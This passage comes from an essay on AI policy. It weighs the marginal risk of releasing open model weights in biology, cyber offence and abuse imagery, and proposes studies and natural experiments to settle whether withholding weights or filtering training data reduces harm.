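Murray and colleagues' estimates, like Righetti's, don't separate open models from closed ones. Casper and colleagues write that it remains unclear how much risk open weights will add compared with closed models. This uncertainty alone could reverse a ranking. Of the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, open weights would cause 1,200 if they accounted for a tenth and 6,000 if they accounted for half, compared with the 3,000 hospital deaths in the illustration above.

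Developers have started to treat what a model would add to existing technology as an important question. OpenAI gave it more weight when testing gpt-oss than in earlier releases.

For biology and hacking, the missing evidence would come from a study comparing groups that use a search engine, a safeguarded closed model and an unrestricted open model, which the early biology studies did not do. If the two groups with models did equally well, people who blame open weights should accept that closed models are about as dangerous. If the open-model group did much better, people who call the marginal risk small should revise that view. For abuse imagery, police could record which software they find on offenders' computers. The case against open image models would be weaker if a large share of the images were made with hosted services, and stronger if that share were very small.

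Even a precise estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test for marginal risk includes no way to weigh it against the benefits of release, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

### Whether defenders can adapt and withholding would help

A model's danger also depends on the defences of the society exposed to it. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model may be acceptable in a society with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them. A country that screens all DNA orders but runs its hospitals on old software could reasonably rank cyber offence above biological risk, and a country with the opposite strengths could reverse the order.

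Each time a much more capable open model appears, researchers could test whether cyber defenders keep up with attackers by comparing how quickly hospitals and utilities repair newly disclosed flaws with how quickly attackers use them. If successful attacks kept rising for a year, that would be evidence that defenders are not keeping up, while a fall caused by defenders using the same model would be evidence that they are. For biology, researchers could regularly audit DNA suppliers and run timed vaccine exercises.

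There is less evidence on whether withholding weights works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and falling to 0.4% if governments and companies also took precautions. Those precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but they combine closed weights, protection against users who try to get past refusals, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Supporters of withholding weights can therefore attribute the reduction to closed weights, while opponents can attribute it to DNA screening. Most of the experts also expected AI to match a top team of virologists at fixing failed experiments only after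 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Instead of withholding a model, developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of public hands by removing hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later attempts to add the material far better than models patched after training. A user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. If the method proved durable against skilled attackers, developers could publish more models safely, which would weaken the view that withholding is the only safe course.

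Cyber offence offers the best natural experiment on withholding models. Open models reportedly took five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Researchers could count how many of the serious flaws Mythos found had been patched on most affected machines by then. If most had, people who call withholding futile should concede that the five-month delay was useful. If most machines were still exposed, supporters of withholding should accept that a delay of that length achieves little unless organisations install patches faster.
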